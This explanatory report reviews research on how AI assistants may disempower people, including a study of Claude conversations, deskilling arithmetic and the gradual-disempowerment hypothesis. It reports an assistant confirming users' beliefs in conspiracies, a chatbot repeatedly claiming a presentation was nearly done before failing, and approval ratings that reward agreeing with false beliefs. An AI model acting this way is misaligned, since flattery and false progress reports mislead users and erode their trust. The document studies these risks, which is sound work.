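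They illustrate these with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince the person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature, which makes the value judgement inauthentic. Or the person might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but ask the assistant to write their public comment and end up with one that fails to express this, so their action does not fit their values. In the last case the person could still have written a good comment themselves, so disempowerment in this sense does not require a loss of skill.

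The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers worked mainly from these ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations, and read users' conversations only with permission.

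Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development. In one group of conversations, users asked the assistant to write romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and seemed to send them almost unchanged. In another, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

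The definition of "potential" for disempowerment is broad enough to include a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescription and shapes what the patient believes about their own health. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or returning to say "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgements. They consider these figures a probable minimum, since people who regret taking advice may never tell the assistant. Regret is also an imperfect sign of harm, because people sometimes regret good decisions, and someone whose values an assistant had changed without their noticing would have no reason to complain.

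The ratings could also be wrong. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Even a low error rate matters when the thing measured is rare. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and a model that wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for about 750 of them.

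To look for a trend, the researchers used a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Anthropic released new models that month, but different people may also have begun to leave ratings, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

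Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Training on users' approval could therefore reward an assistant for agreeing with a false belief or for taking over a decision. A thumbs-up can't show what happened after a user sent a message or confronted a relative, because it was given beforehand.

Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and Claude models rated Claude's conversations. Anthropic has an interest in low rates, but it published a finding that reflects badly on its product, and outsiders could not easily have obtained the data. The results may not apply to other assistants.

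### People who feel more capable

Satisfied users may also be right that the assistant helped them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025 they collected diaries, interviewed the participants and observed them at home and at work. Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. For example, a father in Singapore used a chatbot to learn enough about autism to judge whether his son's specialists were any good, when he would otherwise have had to trust them.

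People kept using AI after serious errors if they felt more capable overall. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult.

Even so, many participants worried about losing skills. One man who used AI for data analysis noticed that he wanted to ask it to do a simple sum, and told himself to do it in his head.

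The study shows how people feel about their use of AI, and warns that feeling more capable may not make a person more capable in the long run. It recruited only daily users, so it left out anyone who had tried a chatbot and given up on it. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot.

Beacock and colleagues found the largest perceived gains among people with unstable lives and little support. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment, and more signs of actual harm, in conversations with vulnerable users. An assistant may both help and mislead such people most because they have few alternatives. Neither study followed people long enough to measure how often each happens.

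### When a lost skill matters

Giving up a skill can be a reasonable choice, because practice takes time. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowering when someone with GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. Let *p* be the chance of needing a skill in a given year, *L* the loss from not having it and *c* the yearly cost of practice. The skill is worth keeping up if

*p* × *L* > *c*

A driver who would lose one hour a year without GPS should not spend 20 hours a year practising with paper maps. The crew of an ocean-going ship could die without GPS, so they might practise even if they never expected to need the skill.

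The need for an old skill is most obvious when the machine fails. A more reliable machine lowers the probability of failure, *p*, but it also gives people less practice, which can raise the loss when a failure does happen, *L*. The Patriot crews had this problem because the Army cut their training while relying more on the automatic mode. Unlike a clinic, which can postpone a colonoscopy when its program is out of order, a missile crew has to respond when the attack comes.

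People also need skill to judge a machine's output, even when the machine is working. In the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, the most experienced radiologists resisted far more of them than the least experienced did. The experiment compared different people, so it does not show that any of them had lost a skill. But it suggests that a hospital whose new radiologists never learned to read X-rays unaided would catch fewer of its program's errors. Checking a GPS takes less skill, because drivers can see whether they have arrived.

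People also need good judgement to accept a system's answer when it is right. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Finally, people may want to take a decision back from a machine that works, for example because they no longer agree with its goal. A welfare agency that wanted to replace income averaging with individual investigations would need enough officers who could work out a person's fortnightly earnings from payslips and employers' records. In the Flash Crash, market makers' staff still knew how to trade by hand, but they could follow only some of the shares. Someone who has let an assistant write every difficult message for a year has a smaller version of the same problem when the other person wants to talk in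 person.

An institution that wants to keep the option of working without AI has to know whether its staff still can. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI. The Polish clinics could do this only because they switched the program off on some days during their trial. A clinic that used AI in every examination would have no unassisted results to compare, and might not discover a decline in skill until the program stopped working.

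## How gradual delegation can erode self-determination

Self-determination is the power of people, alone or together, to make and revise the decisions that shape their lives. A person exercises it by choosing a job or leaving a partner, and a town exercises it by setting its budget or voting out its mayor. Losing self-determination is different from losing a skill. Doctors who can no longer work well without an AI program have lost a skill, and if they want to stop using the program but can't, they have also lost some self-determination.

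### Good decisions that are not one's own

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, defines personal autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, from one's own motives and without outside control. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, or desires about what to want. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and also wish that he didn't. A machine that met his every craving would work against his efforts to become the person he wants to be.

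Krook compares the future he fears to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over decisions for someone who cannot make them in their own interest. He imagines an AI far more capable than people looking after humanity in the same way. Its decisions might be excellent, just as a human guardian may pay the bills on time and pick a better doctor than the ward would have. But the ward cannot overrule or dismiss the guardian, so the decisions are not the ward's own.

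Accuracy figures do not capture the loss of self-determination, because they need a right answer that does not depend on who decides. Whether a growth in the bowel is an adenoma does not depend on what the patient prefers, but a career is harder to score because it is right for someone partly because they chose it. The same is true of collective decisions. Suppose a town votes by 52% to 48% to build a library instead of a swimming pool. A machine trained on past votes might have predicted the result and saved the cost of the ballot, but residents would have missed the debate, in which some of them could have changed their minds.

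Krook goes further and argues that nothing can compensate for a loss of autonomy. He likens people who let a machine run their lives to the "happy slave" whom American slave owners invoked to defend slavery, and he argues that captives are never truly happy. This claims more than the argument needs. People give up small amounts of autonomy all the time, such as when they follow an orchestra's conductor. And a slave who really was happy would still be wronged, because his owner could sell him tomorrow. The comparison with slavery fits only when people cannot take back the decisions they hand over, so it matters a great deal how hard it is to do so.

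### How the cost of taking a decision back grows

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year. Its staff are right 90% of the time and a machine is right 92% of the time, so handing the decisions to the machine prevents 2,000 errors a year. The staff then lose one percentage point of accuracy each year through lack of practice.

| Years since the handover | Machine's accuracy | Staff's accuracy | Extra errors in the first year if staff take over again |
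|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 90% | 2,000 |
| 3 | 92% | 87% | 5,000 |
| 5 | 92% | 85% | 7,000 |
| 10 | 92% | 80% | 12,000 |

After *t* years, returning the decisions to officials lowers accuracy by 2 + *t* percentage points, or 12 points after ten years. Keeping the machine therefore results in fewer errors every year. But suppose the public comes to dislike the machine's goals and would accept up to 5,000 extra errors a year to have officials decide again. The public could switch back within that limit for the first three years. After that, switching would add more than 5,000 errors a year, so the public would keep the machine despite disliking its goals.

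The staff could relearn their job, but slowly. If they regain a point a year, the office makes 12,000 extra errors in the first year, 11,000 in the second and 75,000 over ten years. If they had never lost the skill, the ten-year total would have been 20,000. An official who proposes the change must defend the 12,000 extra errors immediately, and may have left the job before the number falls.

The office could have avoided most of this by leaving a fifth of the cases to its staff. If that much practice kept them at 90%, overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 90% = 91.6%, which means 400 more errors a year than with the machine alone. Those extra errors may be worth accepting to keep the choice open. But a manager who ends the practice gets credit for 400 fewer errors, while a successor is left with less accurate staff. Decisions that each look right over one year can therefore lead to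 a poor result over ten years.

The loss of a point a year is an invented figure, and the evidence on deskilling is mixed. If staff lost only a tenth of a point a year, taking the decisions back after ten years would lower accuracy by only three points. The gap can also grow because the machine improves. If the machine rose from 92% to 97% while the staff stayed at 90%, taking the decisions back would lower accuracy by seven points, but that gap is the benefit of using a better machine. The loss of self-determination is harder to defend when the gap grows because people have become worse at deciding.

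Institutions also adapt to delegation. An office that delegates its decisions may close its training course and give up the rooms where staff interviewed claimants. The department running Robodebt would have needed about 52 times as many staff as before to review cases by hand at the pace of the automatic letters.

People can begin adapting to a machine before it is ready. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people and firms have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to replace. If students stop training as translators because they expect machines to take the work, there will be fewer translators, and employers will need the machines sooner.

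*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar loss inside governments. Each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, and experts in slow-moving risks leave because nobody lets them finish their work. Eventually too few people remain who could challenge an AI system's recommendations. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, because the simulation concerns AI systems that do not exist yet and cannot be checked against past cases.

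Sahoo's remedy is deliberate inefficiency, the same idea as leaving a fifth of the cases to staff. Governments would protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems and require people to deliberate over the most important decisions, even where a machine would be faster.

### Competition against those who hold out

An institution that accepts this inefficiency may lose to one that doesn't. Suppose two rival delivery firms both prefer to keep human dispatchers. The scores in the table show how much the owners value each outcome, counting both profit and human control.

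| | Firm B keeps its dispatchers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its dispatchers** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 5, B: 12 |
| **Firm A automates** | A: 12, B: 5 | A: 8, B: 8 |

Firm A scores higher by automating, whether firm B keeps its human dispatchers (12 instead of 10) or automates (8 instead of 5). The same holds for firm B. Both therefore automate and score 8, although both would have preferred the 10 they had before. A law requiring human dispatchers everywhere would solve the problem for these two firms.

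No government can impose such a law on others. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face the same pressure in defence and economic policy, and warn that those that delegate the most could become the most powerful. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Firms that delegate less sometimes have the competitive advantage. A slower rival with better checks would have avoided Knight Capital's losses. But such losses are rare and come late, while automation produces savings every month.

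### Why institutions need people

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose its influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying, because the systems can do very little unless enough people work, buy things and follow orders.

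Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Someone in a rich city can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money and the customer has a wage to spend. If AI did most of the work, that wage might disappear. The money would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to produce what everyone else needs.

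Culture depends on people to believe and repeat ideas. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. An idea that AI systems write, recommend and repeat to one another would not face this limit.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows only that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another through public text.

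States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to give their subjects more say. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, because they need less from them. If an AI-run economy supplied the taxes and machines did the paperwork and policing, any government could come to need less from its citizens in the same way.

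People might not notice the loss at first because they could be getting richer. In a hypothetical economy, total income rises from 100 to 900 and people's income rises from 60 to 90, while the rest goes to operating AI systems. People have 50% more income, but their share of the total has fallen from 60% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

People's loss of economic power becomes absolute if they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose their share of income falls from 60% to 10%, and that they and AI operations spend the same fraction of income on land. People's share of land would then also fall from 60% to 10%, and because the amount of land is fixed, they would have less of it. They could afford more of whatever AI makes cheap and still have too little land for homes and farms.

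### Whether the effects reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to rescue a failing one can shift the burden onto the healthy part. For example, if voters taxed AI companies to give everybody an income, the state would have to support its citizens. People who once funded the government would then live on its payments, so they would have less influence over it and be more under its control. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to shape the law and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

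In a simple model, people lose one point of influence a year in each of three systems (the economy, culture and the state). Every point already lost in one system also changes the yearly loss in each of the other two.

| Effect of each point lost in another system | Influence lost per system after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 20 points |
| Adds 0.05 points a year | 15.9 points | 57.3 points |
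| Restores 0.05 points a year | 6.5 points | 8.8 points |

When losses in one system provoke a correction in the others, the total loss of influence never exceeds 10 points. When they cause more losses, the total grows faster and faster. Nobody can measure influence in such units, but the hypothesis holds only if the second effect is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues show that this effect is possible, because losses can spread between the three systems as easily as corrections can, but they do not show that it is the stronger one. The tobacco industry's history includes both effects, since many governments eventually restricted smoking and public opinion turned against it.

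### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control, which may leave people feeling disempowered or cause them to lose mental abilities. Experts in each risk divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included harms such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy.

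Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, or among the five that experts most often named as a top concern. The top two concerns were weapons and cyberattacks (named by 26.8% of experts) and the centralisation of power (23.5%). But the experts considered all 24 risks serious. On average, they gave each one at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Only five risks exceeded 10%, and loss of agency was not one of them, so its average estimate was between 5% and 10%.

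The experts' written reasons suggest that they had different harms in mind. One cited gradual disempowerment and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with precautions. Another focused on suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. A third worried that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to "just turn it off". That expert thought the worst outcomes might come later, but the best chance to prevent them could fall within the five years.

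A five-year horizon is better suited to rating the risk of a cyberattack than that of a slow loss of influence. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may have made security threats easier to picture than gradual social change. The ratings may therefore understate the long-term risk. But they may also overstate it, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

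The experts were more worried about the centralisation of power, which they gave an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe under current practices and an 11% chance with precautions. In that scenario, some people gain the influence that others lose, and it may make little difference to those who lose it whether it goes to a machine or to the machine's owner.

### Objections and replies

Institutions often serve people badly already, so people may have less to lose than the hypothesis assumes. Plantation owners, for example, depended entirely on enslaved workers and still treated them brutally. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions respond to people to some degree, not that they are just. The history of slavery also shows that being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate. Workers whom nobody needs would have little protection either, because their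 refusal would have no effect.

No country has yet tested whether democracy survives when hardly anyone's work is needed. Some cases suggest that votes and laws can protect people without much help from their economic role. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote, and Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to retire one day, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

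AI could also give citizens more power. A Robodebt recipient with a capable assistant might have learned within minutes that the department had averaged their income, and could have had an appeal ready the same day. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. This help increases people's influence only if the assistant works for them and the other side does not gain more from AI. The institution must also be willing to act on a good argument, but Robodebt's averaging continued even after recipients had won appeals against it.

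Perhaps the owners of AI could keep control, as shareholders control a company whose work they do not understand. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership may therefore not be enough to keep control during rapid growth. However, the aristocrats lost power to people with their own ambitions. An AI system that did what its owners wanted would not compete with them in that way.

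Even if the owners kept control, most people would benefit only if they were owners too or could outvote the owners. Voters could demand a share of the profits while their votes still count for a lot. Giving every citizen shares that no government could take back would leave people less dependent on the state than a monthly payment would. Courts and officials would still have to be willing to enforce this.

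The most philosophical objection is that choosing to delegate is itself an exercise of autonomy. Someone who lets an assistant plan every meal because they would rather think about music has not lost control of their life, and forbidding this in the name of autonomy would be odd. Krook would answer that people should not trade away their autonomy for convenience, but that principle rules out too much. A more persuasive test is whether the person can change their mind later, and how difficult that would be.

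The objection is also weaker for collective decisions. Suppose most of a bank's customers switch to its app, each for good reasons, and the bank closes its branches. Neither the customers who switched nor the customer who wanted to speak to a manager agreed to the closures. Many private choices to delegate can produce a result that no one voted for. Children also inherit the arrangements their parents chose, after those arrangements have become harder to change.

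### What has happened and what remains a forecast

People already delegate many personal and official decisions, and some of them regret it. Companies lobby against regulation of AI, and states compete to develop it. There is also some weaker evidence of lost skill. The larger claims remain forecasts. No government has replaced its taxpayers or its army with AI. The labour share that Kulveit and colleagues cite had stayed roughly constant, so their figures do not yet show an economy that can do without workers.

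The claim that the loss would be irreversible has the least support. Australia eventually stopped Robodebt, and California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. Both reversals depended on judges, journalists and regulators with the power to insist on them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this power would decline, so past reversals do not refute them. But if any successful correction can be explained as happening before the decline, their prediction needs other evidence.

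Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how hard laws have become for people to understand. Most of these track how much people delegate, which can rise without anyone losing the power to stop. A more direct measure of that power would follow institutions that try to take a decision back from a machine, and record how many succeed, how long it takes and how many extra errors they make in the first year.
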